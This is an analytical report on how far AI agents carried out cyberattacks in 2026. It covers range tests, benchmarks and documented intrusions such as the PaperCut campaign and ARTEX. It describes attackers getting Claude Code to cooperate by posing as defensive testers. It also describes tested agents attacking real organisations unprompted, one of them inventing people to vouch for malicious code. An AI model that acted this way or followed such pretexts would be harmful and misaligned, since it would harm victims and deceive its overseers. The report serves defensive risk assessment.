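According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, and progress exceeded its forecasts of cyber capability even though it had been raising them throughout the year. AISI built the network and had tested more models on ranges than almost anyone, so its mistake about how long Zero Energy would last should lower confidence in any forecast of when the next range will be solved.

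### How much the test conditions mattered

The most serious weakness in the result is an error in the network's router. AISI had meant the models to start outside the network and break into an exposed machine before they could reach anything else. The error let them disguise their traffic as internal, so they could contact internal services and domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, directly from their starting machine, though they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as "a position of assumed compromise". AISI did not catch the error in its own review.

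At Alder, this would be like the intruder connecting to the office servers from the car park without going through the print server. The result is therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do once they have a foothold, but poor evidence of whether they can get one on a hardened network.

Real networks are full of unnoticed errors, such as Alder's forgotten print server, but a result that depended on one particular error cannot show how often a model would find a different one in someone else's network. The comparison between the models is less affected, because the error was in the network itself and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage. It still failed every time.

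Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI switched off Windows' virtualisation-based security because it did not run well on the simulated computers, which were themselves virtual machines. This disabled Credential Guard, which keeps password hashes and similar secrets in an isolated part of memory, where an intruder who controls the machine cannot simply read them. Since the whole exercise was about stealing a credential, this may have mattered a good deal, but AISI would have to repeat the test with the protection on to find out how much. The machines also lacked any fixes issued from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A company that patches promptly would have been better protected, but many companies are further behind.

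The network's machines had automated protection, but there were no people or AI agents to respond to alarms. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate. AISI acknowledges that such a network is unusual today. It is hard to tell whether these differences made it easier or harder to attack, because cloud services would have added systems unfamiliar to the models, while careless users and old machines would have given them more ways to advance.

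The objective was also narrow. A run ended when the model submitted the correct hash, so the test did not cover stealing the research, damaging systems or staying hidden afterwards. An intruder with that administrator account controls the Windows machines that hold the research, which makes this gap smaller, but copying a large amount of data unnoticed is still a different skill.

The lack of internet access made the attack harder because the models could not look up documentation or download tools. In a separate exercise with seven models and 122 runs on two ranges, AISI had allowed internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI also says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve on the Zero Energy results, and it treats those results as a minimum.

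AISI tested the models without the restrictions on cyber work that OpenAI puts on its public versions, because it wanted to know what the models can do. The result doesn't show how easily a member of the public could get them to do the same.

### Real software and longer scenarios

A simulated network contains ordinary software arranged for a test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, describes how the model was tested on finding weaknesses in current, unaltered products. The test uses FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that each give the model a security objective on real software or hardware with no planted flaw. Some challenges can be solved only by finding a zero-day.

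| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorted the challenges into tiers by predicted difficulty, but here too, human judgement was a poor guide to difficulty for the models. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The Elite result is clearer, since neither model solved any challenges in that tier.

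During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines such code, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over a normally configured browser. The model also found that, on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the makers.

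CyScenarioBench is closer to what AISI's ranges measure, because the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures over a whole attack. GPT-5.3 Codex completed none of its scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59%. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Its average success rate is below 90% mostly because it doesn't solve those nine scenarios every time it tries.

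Irregular concludes that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run, but the two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". A FrontierCyber challenge can require finding a flaw in one well-defended product. On a network like Zero Energy, an attacker may be able to exploit the trust between machines even if each product is sound, and AISI had also turned off some of the protections. GPT-6 Astra appears to be better at finding paths between systems than at breaking into the strongest individual ones.

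### Going unnoticed

AISI's ranges had no security team to evade. Irregular's short tasks do test evasion, which means avoiding detection, and they suggest that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much less at this than at attacking. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but from 51% to 52% on evasion. The suite has only 22 tasks across all three categories, so the evasion scores rest on few examples.

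A noisy agent can still do well on a range where nobody reads the alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, and the test cannot show whether a security operations centre would have caught it in the first hour or not at all. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an early attempt to fill this gap, added an AI defender to two simulated networks. The attacking agent took over one network and failed on the other.

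Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made a similar distinction after Zero Energy. He wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This last judgement is the relevant one for a firm like Alder, which has no security team.

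According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside. That should show how much the router error helped. AISI would also need to put defenders on the network to find out whether a model can complete the task while someone is trying to stop it.

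## How much of a real attack do AI agents now carry out?

Real networks have most of what AISI's ranges left out, but real intrusions are much less well documented. Researchers can read every command an agent runs on a range, while investigators of a real intrusion must rely on the traces the attacker left, which may show what the software did but not who directed it.

Most of these investigators work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google and Anthropic also sell AI models, so they have an interest in how capable the models look and in being seen to catch people who misuse them. Their findings can still be right, and several of the best accounts are based on files that attackers accidentally left open to the internet. But the counts and timestamps in these accounts are more trustworthy than the language used to characterize the attacks.

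### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the attackers got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

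People chose the targets and built the scaffold. Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions.

The 80 to 90% figure depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 commands and five human approvals. The agent took 99.5% of the actions. If the agent worked for 60 hours and a person spent three hours studying each approval, the agent did 80% of the work by time. If only choosing the victims and the data to steal counts, the agent did almost none of it. Anthropic did not publish a count that outsiders could repeat, so the figure is best read as "most of the hands-on work".

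Outside researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file names, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Without them, nobody else could confirm the campaign from the report alone. Some researchers also doubted that the agent had worked as well as reported. Anthropic itself gave them some support by acknowledging that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which limits how much human work it saved.

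In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. It attributed the score to their use of an agent to coordinate the attack. Anthropic was assessing its own case, but its underlying claim, that the attackers used familiar techniques with a new division of labour, is modest and plausible. However, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

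### Wider attacks in the first half of 2026

Amazon's threat intelligence team reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker got in through weak passwords on management pages exposed to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

Commercial AI services wrote much of this attacker's software and suggested what to do next, while the attacker decided which networks to pursue. Amazon judged the attacker's own skills to be limited. The attacker mostly failed on well-protected networks and moved on to easier ones. The campaign is good evidence that AI lets an unremarkable criminal target hundreds of victims, but the AI acted with much less autonomy than in the 2025 espionage.

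A second mass campaign had a similar division of labour. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server from which an attacker scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, supported the work, and an automated pipeline scored the results and collected passwords. The operator then sorted through the access gained and checked the stolen data. Automation produced far more break-ins than one person could use, so the operator's main job became choosing among them.

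In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but still required a valid password. AI seems to have helped make the exploit, but people planned the attack, which was meant to hit many victims at once. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented it.

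Meanwhile, espionage groups were leaving agents to work alone for longer. In July, the security company Hunt.io found a server that an attacker was using against Thailand's finance ministry. According to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), an agent was mapping the ministry's network with nobody watching. Mapping a network is only an early part of an intrusion, but it can take a person many hours.

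According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator behind an attack on Taiwan combined two open-source agent projects into a system that could coordinate up to eight subordinate agents at once. The attack reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government suppliers and a government email system. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August, but that doesn't establish whether its autonomy was "unprecedented" against a government, as an executive at the security company Dream Security claimed.

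### PaperCut, from advisory to mass intrusion

PaperCut is software for managing an organisation's printing, and Alder Joinery's print server could easily be running it. In late August 2026, its maker disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on the server. An attacker, probably Russian-speaking, then used AI agents to break into hundreds of organisations.

The campaign is unusually well documented because the attacker left their working files on an open server. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed the timeline.

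| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory, along with the software from before and after the fix |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the two versions, develop exploits and test them on servers in Africa |
| 16:04 | The software asks the attacker for permission to continue |
| 16:09 | A new scanning tool finds 462 systems that may be vulnerable |
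| 16:35 | The attacker's side builds a practice network with its own PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 19:14 | The target list excludes 28 countries |
| 21:00 | Domain administrator at the Australian victim |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 17:01 | A web application firewall stops an attempt |
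| 17:15 | The campaign's software finds and fixes one of its own bugs |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in in GreyNoise's timeline |

The attacker compromised the first victim three hours and 55 minutes after starting with an empty workspace, and eventually compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the installations were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to deliberate targeting of schools.

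GreyNoise credits the campaign to hundreds of agents running in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on the same server, reports that an ordinary program, which could handle 200 targets at once, carried out the repeated break-in attempts. AI appears to have helped write that program, worked out why it failed on some targets and changed it for the next round. The figure of eleven break-ins in 26 seconds therefore mostly reflects how fast conventional software runs once it works. The agents' contribution is easier to see in the four hours before the first break-in and in the repairs afterwards.

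Those repairs were extensive. On 1 September, the project sorted 291 failed targets by cause. On 161, the attack seemed to start but never returned the expected result. On another 60, the attacker could run a command but could not create an administrator account. The project then divided those 60 again, because a refused permission needed a different response from a machine that did not run Windows. It also kept notes on what it had finished, what was blocking it and what to try next, so that a new session could continue the work.

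The same notes show that a person was involved. One entry mentions material "requested by user", and another records that the user interrupted a long scan. The attacker, or somebody working with them, also decided which countries to avoid. GreyNoise's timeline has no events for the ten hours between the first domain administrator account and the next morning's refinement of the target list. Those hours run from midnight to ten in the morning in Moscow, so the agents may have been waiting for instructions from someone who was asleep. This is a guess, since the timeline lists only selected events and the agents could have been active overnight.

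The permission request at 16:04 is also ambiguous. The next recorded event came less than five minutes later, which left little time for anyone to study what the agents proposed. The request may have been a routine feature of the scaffold that the attacker approved with little scrutiny, or the attacker may have been following closely enough to decide quickly.

The agents did not always follow the attacker's exclusion list. GreyNoise counted 20 compromised installations in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep South Africa, Brazil, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, which suggests that somebody noticed. Criminals may avoid certain countries for fear of their police, so mistakes like this are a practical reason for them to keep supervising their agents.

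### How deep the PaperCut intrusions went

Breaking into a print server is a foothold, and most of the PaperCut intrusions did not get far past it.

| Stage reached | Installations | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run on the print server | 440 | 100% |
| Passwords or other credentials collected | 280 | 64% |
| Secrets of the operating system or domain collected | 147 | 33% |
| Domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

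The attacker reached domain administrator at only 12 organisations, eight of them in the first hour of the full campaign. (GreyNoise's timeline puts the first in Australia, but its country table lists none there, so the total may be off by one.) GreyNoise attributes the delays to the attacker not following up on every victim straight away, so the low total doesn't show that the other networks resisted. The total might also have been higher if GreyNoise had observed the campaign for longer.

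Many failures were real, however. By 3 September, Blackpoint found 398 systems left in the attacker's queue for deeper intrusion, 367 of them marked as failed or incomplete. Security software on some machines blocked the attacker's tools, so the project had to look for other methods. At one organisation, a Cloudflare web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server, stopped the attack at the start. GreyNoise reasonably concludes that ordinary hardening still works against attackers who use AI.

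Blackpoint says the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The maker had disclosed the flaws, a person gave directions, and the techniques were well known. GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell access, so it is unclear whether the agents could have achieved the attacker's goal.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence on record of what agents do in practice. Two companies examined the attacker's own files, which Blackpoint found through an attack it had contained. Their accounts are not fully independent, since both companies sell security services and relied largely on the same server, but they agree on the main events. Blackpoint was also cautious about how much the agents did autonomously, although a stronger claim would have served its commercial interest.

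### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

The PaperCut attacker had to put a toolkit together. ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, saves an attacker much of that work. In penetration testing, specialists attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. A developer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of misuse, but copies are still in circulation.

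ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, relies on outside models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and its agents turn an operator's instructions into tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. A person therefore still sets the goal, but the agents can survey the target, look for weaknesses, exploit them and take data. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports.

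The best-established harm is in South Korea, where attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that they combined ARTEX with Claude Code. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that yielded about 8.2 million records, mostly with the help of ARTEX. The arrests don't prove guilt, but the police have no commercial reason to exaggerate.

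Other ARTEX figures need more care. In October, attackers used stolen application identities from a cloud backup service, ConnectWise, to try to access its customers' Microsoft accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK says that number refers to attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers. The smaller number, about 7% of the larger, is safer to plan with, though it may rise as more customers check.

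Reports about a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda conflict in the same way. According to iAfrica, CrowdStrike says the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts the number of breached targets at about 140 in 11 days. Those targets may be individual systems rather than whole organisations, so the figure of nine is clearer.

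Agents can also be wrong about their own success. Amazon's decoy systems captured the records of agents, probably ARTEX's, that were hunting for passwords to commercial AI services and using the stolen access to continue the hunt. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems. In the PaperCut project, one check counted a break-in as successful before any connection had opened, and a later session corrected the check. Investigators who count victims from an attacker's files may repeat errors like these, so confirmation from victims is valuable.

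### The exploit_agent server

Google reported in November 2026 that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its evidence came from another exposed server, which held a system called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that connected several models, compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it.

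Hindustan Times reports that it did this round the clock and, without waiting for anyone's approval, attacked sites that still had the old version. The operator had already made the broader choices by setting up the system, connecting the models and presumably deciding which applications to watch. A comment in one of the settings files calls exploit_agent a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out.

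The evidence about results is much weaker. The server held stolen data and scripts for moving through victims' networks, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that an exploit written by the system led to the theft. The operator could have stolen the data by ordinary means and kept it on the same machine. The operator also seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google's data do not show how many French sites were compromised.

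Investigators know a good deal about what the PaperCut attacker achieved, and a person was clearly involved in that attack. They have good evidence that exploit_agent was designed to run without approvals, but can't say how well it worked. Its autonomy also covers only part of an intrusion, from a published patch to an attempted break-in. Investigators found scripts for the later stages on the server, but that doesn't show that an agent chose when to run them.

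Google also describes drawbacks of letting agents run unchecked. The agents generate a lot of recognisable traffic, and models sometimes invent details or even targets. This may not matter to an attacker who can reach thousands of websites with little effort, but it would matter to one who needs to stay hidden in a particular ministry's network for a year.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, agents under test also attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. METR reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs that AISI had given internet access, 17 of them by Anthropic's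 Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and doesn't know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The testers had set the agents a task and removed some safeguards, but no person chose the victims. That isn't clearly true of even the most automated criminal attacks.

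### The European Commission and the DWP

Two attacks on governments in late 2026 drew wide attention to AI, but much less is public about them than about PaperCut. The European Commission detected one of them on 22 October. A spokesperson later called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attacker.

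The link to ARTEX rests on a Politico report, cited by Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, that CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, had identified ARTEX in the attack. The link is credible because CERT-EU had warned on 5 November of AI-driven activity against EU bodies that very probably involved ARTEX. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, and the attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission first said it had no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, a Commission website since suspended.

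Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attack on 26 November and took services offline. Payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence that personal details had leaked, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is the government's assessment, not a completed forensic finding. The government has not said which tools the attacker used or who was responsible.

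Officials have said that AI was involved in both attacks, but nobody has published which decisions a person made, how far an agent got alone or whether an attacker without AI would have done the same. Some of the disruption came from the defenders' precautions, so the length of an outage is a poor measure of the attacker's skill. The NCSC's wider description of the autumn's attacks fits the better-documented cases. It says that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

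## Is AI becoming a complete attacker?

In the PaperCut campaign, agents helped to write and repair the tools that broke into hundreds of print servers, but a person directed them along the way. On Zero Energy, the models worked without human direction, but nobody was defending the network. A complete attacker would receive an objective and do the rest alone against a live defence.

A complete attacker is a whole system that includes the model, the scaffold, the stolen accounts and the rented servers, so a test of the model can cover only part of it.

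### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human involvement, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also counts as Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

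Only the condition about end-to-end strategies describes an attack, and it is close to the definition of a complete attacker. It is stricter in requiring a novel strategy and a hardened target. An attack on an ordinary company needs neither, so a system could be a complete attacker against Alder Joinery without reaching Critical. The condition is also looser, because it doesn't require defenders who respond or an operation of any particular length, so a Critical model could fail against a company with an alert security team.

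The High level is more relevant to ordinary companies. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since February 2026, but a model can also qualify just by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description is close to a paraphrase of the condition about zero-days, and most of OpenAI's published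 evidence also concerns zero-days.

The most telling evidence comes from tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave the model an objective, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not suggest ideas or warn the model about dead ends. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working chain of exploits against a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

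Irregular's finding that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets is hard to reconcile with this. Resources may explain some of the gap, since Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and set the model to very high effort. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI is withholding product names and configurations while the flaws may still be unpatched. That is the right decision, but it means the claim about "many" hardened systems rests largely on OpenAI's word.

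The framework has a separate category, Long-range Autonomy, for a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it. OpenAI classes this as a research category, meaning it is still working out the threats and how to measure them. A Critical rating for cybersecurity therefore doesn't mean OpenAI has found that Astra can run a campaign.

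### Four premises

The case that AI is becoming a complete attacker needs four things to be true of the same system:

1. It can do each stage of an intrusion.
2. It can chain the stages together.
3. It can do this against a defence that responds.
4. It can sustain an operation that serves an attacker's purpose.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Doing each stage

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives an unusually broad view of what attackers ask AI to do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, or goals, such as gaining privileges or moving to another machine. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics.

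This shows that somebody asked AI for help with every stage, not that AI can carry out every stage. The requests were also concentrated on preparation. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Less than 9% of everything the researchers recorded involved gaining privileges, moving between machines, copying data out or causing damage.

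The low share doesn't mean that AI is bad at the later stages, because many of these attackers may never have got inside a network and so would have had no use for the help. The accounts also predate the strongest current models and include only people Anthropic caught, so someone running a DeepSeek model, as the PaperCut attacker did, would not appear. Requests did move towards work inside networks during the year. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves, while tool development fell by 12%.

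Capability tests are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra also solved 99.2% of the challenges on SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on privately written programs, when allowed four tries at each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

Evasion is the clearest exception, with an average success rate of 52%. In Guru and colleagues' data, 84.4% of the accounts used AI to get around defences, and evasion made up more of the activity than any other tactic. The data do not show how often the AI's help worked.

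It is also doubtful in some cases whether agents can gain initial access. The Astra models started Zero Energy with more access than AISI intended, so their success there is poor evidence that they can break into a hardened network. The PaperCut agents did break in from outside, but through flaws the vendor had already disclosed. Neither case involved tricking an employee, which is how many intrusions begin. Agents can carry out most stages of an attack against ordinary targets, but no system has been publicly shown to carry out all of them against a well-defended one.

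### The arithmetic of chains and retries

Being good at each stage is not enough if errors accumulate. If an attack has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and any failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is:

P = pⁿ

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* includes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 19% of its attempts. At 99% it would finish 72%, and it would need about 97.9% to finish half. This is the best arithmetical argument for scepticism, because it shows that an agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its attempts.

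Retries help the attacker. If a whole attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Mythos Preview's first success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, which gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Even the agent that finishes 19% of its attempts would have about a 66% chance.

Real attacks break these assumptions in several ways, and the effects don't all point in one direction. An agent that notices a failed command can try something else, so an error need not end the attempt. Recovery makes a surprisingly large difference over 32 steps:

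| How the agent does on each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| Succeeds 95% of the time, and any error ends the attempt | 19% |
| Succeeds 95% of the time and repairs half its errors | 44% |
| Succeeds 95% of the time and gets one more equally good try after an error | 92% |
| Succeeds 99% of the time, and any error ends the attempt | 72% |

An agent that checks its work can outperform a more accurate one that doesn't. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models repaired their own tools during Zero Energy, a kind of recovery the simple formula leaves out.

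Failures also have shared causes, which can make long chains easier than the formula implies and retries less useful. An agent that cannot reverse-engineer a certain kind of program today will probably fail at it tomorrow too. In an extreme case, an agent gets every step right on 95% of networks and every step wrong on the other 5%. Its average step success rate is still 95%, but it completes 95% of the networks instead of the 19% the formula implies, and a hundred more attempts at the rest would not help.

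CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole operations, shows some of this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, but OpenAI reports that it never solved four of the ten scenarios, so it must have averaged about 45% on the other six. An attacker who planned around the 27% average would underestimate the model on some targets and overestimate it on others.

A failed attempt can also alert the defender. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of exposing the attacker, and that exposure ends the campaign against that target. A further attempt then happens only if the last one failed and nobody noticed. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance of succeeding within five is:

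0.3 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴), where r = 0.7 × (1 − d)

If nobody ever notices the failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 83%, as before. If half of all failures raise an alarm, it drops to 46%, and if every failure does, it is 30%, because the attacker gets only one attempt. Good monitoring therefore removes most of the benefit of retrying, but only at the target that has it. An attacker who does not care which company pays can move to the next one, and the first company's alarm does not help the second unless somebody passes on a warning.

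The arithmetic does not show whether agents chain stages well in practice, but results from cyber ranges and CyScenarioBench suggest that the best models now do, at least in simulation.

The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is still an important example of a real attack because the attackers had Claude Code carry the results of one stage into the next. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of coordination, so an analyst who only counts techniques would miss it. People still made several important decisions, so the campaign is much better evidence that agents can chain stages than that they can do so alone.

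### Against a defence that responds

AISI and the NCSC are both cautious about generalizing from the Zero Energy results. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, says that an attacker would still have to get into the network and "avoid or outpace any detection or security team actively monitoring and responding". The attacker would also face developers' safeguards, which were not part of the tests described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

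Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC is just as cautious about the results, but still used them to urge organisations to build resilience. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) presents the progress of AI models as changing the risks every organisation faces. These positions are compatible because a result can justify urgent preparation without proving that the worst case has arrived.

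Mathur doubts that the barriers AISI describes would meaningfully stop an attack. This doubt seems too strong for companies that monitor their networks, since ordinary security software stopped many attempts in the PaperCut campaign without human involvement. In one of the few tests with an active AI defender, the attacking agent took over one network and failed on the other.

AISI's word "outpace" matters, though, because an intruder that finishes before anyone reacts does not need to hide. Google has observed that current tools give up stealth for speed, and whether this is a weakness depends on how quickly the victim responds. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours. A security operations centre that disconnects suspicious machines within minutes would have had many chances to stop it. At Alder, where the technician goes home at half past five, the same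 run could begin and end before anyone looked at a screen.

Nobody has shown an agent beating a competent human team from start to finish, which is the main objection to calling AI a complete attacker. The objection is fair, but it reflects a lack of tests more than a record of failures, and it assumes a better defence than many companies have. Alder's live defence, for example, consists of antivirus software and one technician. The best models could quite plausibly already get through defences like that without help. That they could beat a well-staffed team is unproven, and the evasion scores are a reason to doubt it.

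### Serving an attacker's purpose

An attack serves a purpose outside the network. Somebody has to choose Alder as a target, set up servers to attack from, keep access for as long as needed, and use the stolen designs to make money or gain an advantage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On that view, people will still set the goals but delegate more of the work to AI.

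This premise is arguably too strict. A complete attacker receives its objective from a person, and that objective may include the choice of victim. An operator can also delegate that choice, for example by asking for furniture designs from any company that has some. The operator of exploit_agent apparently did something similar with websites running unpatched software. Agents may also be able to supply some of their own infrastructure. Amazon's decoys recorded agents trying to do this with stolen access to AI services.

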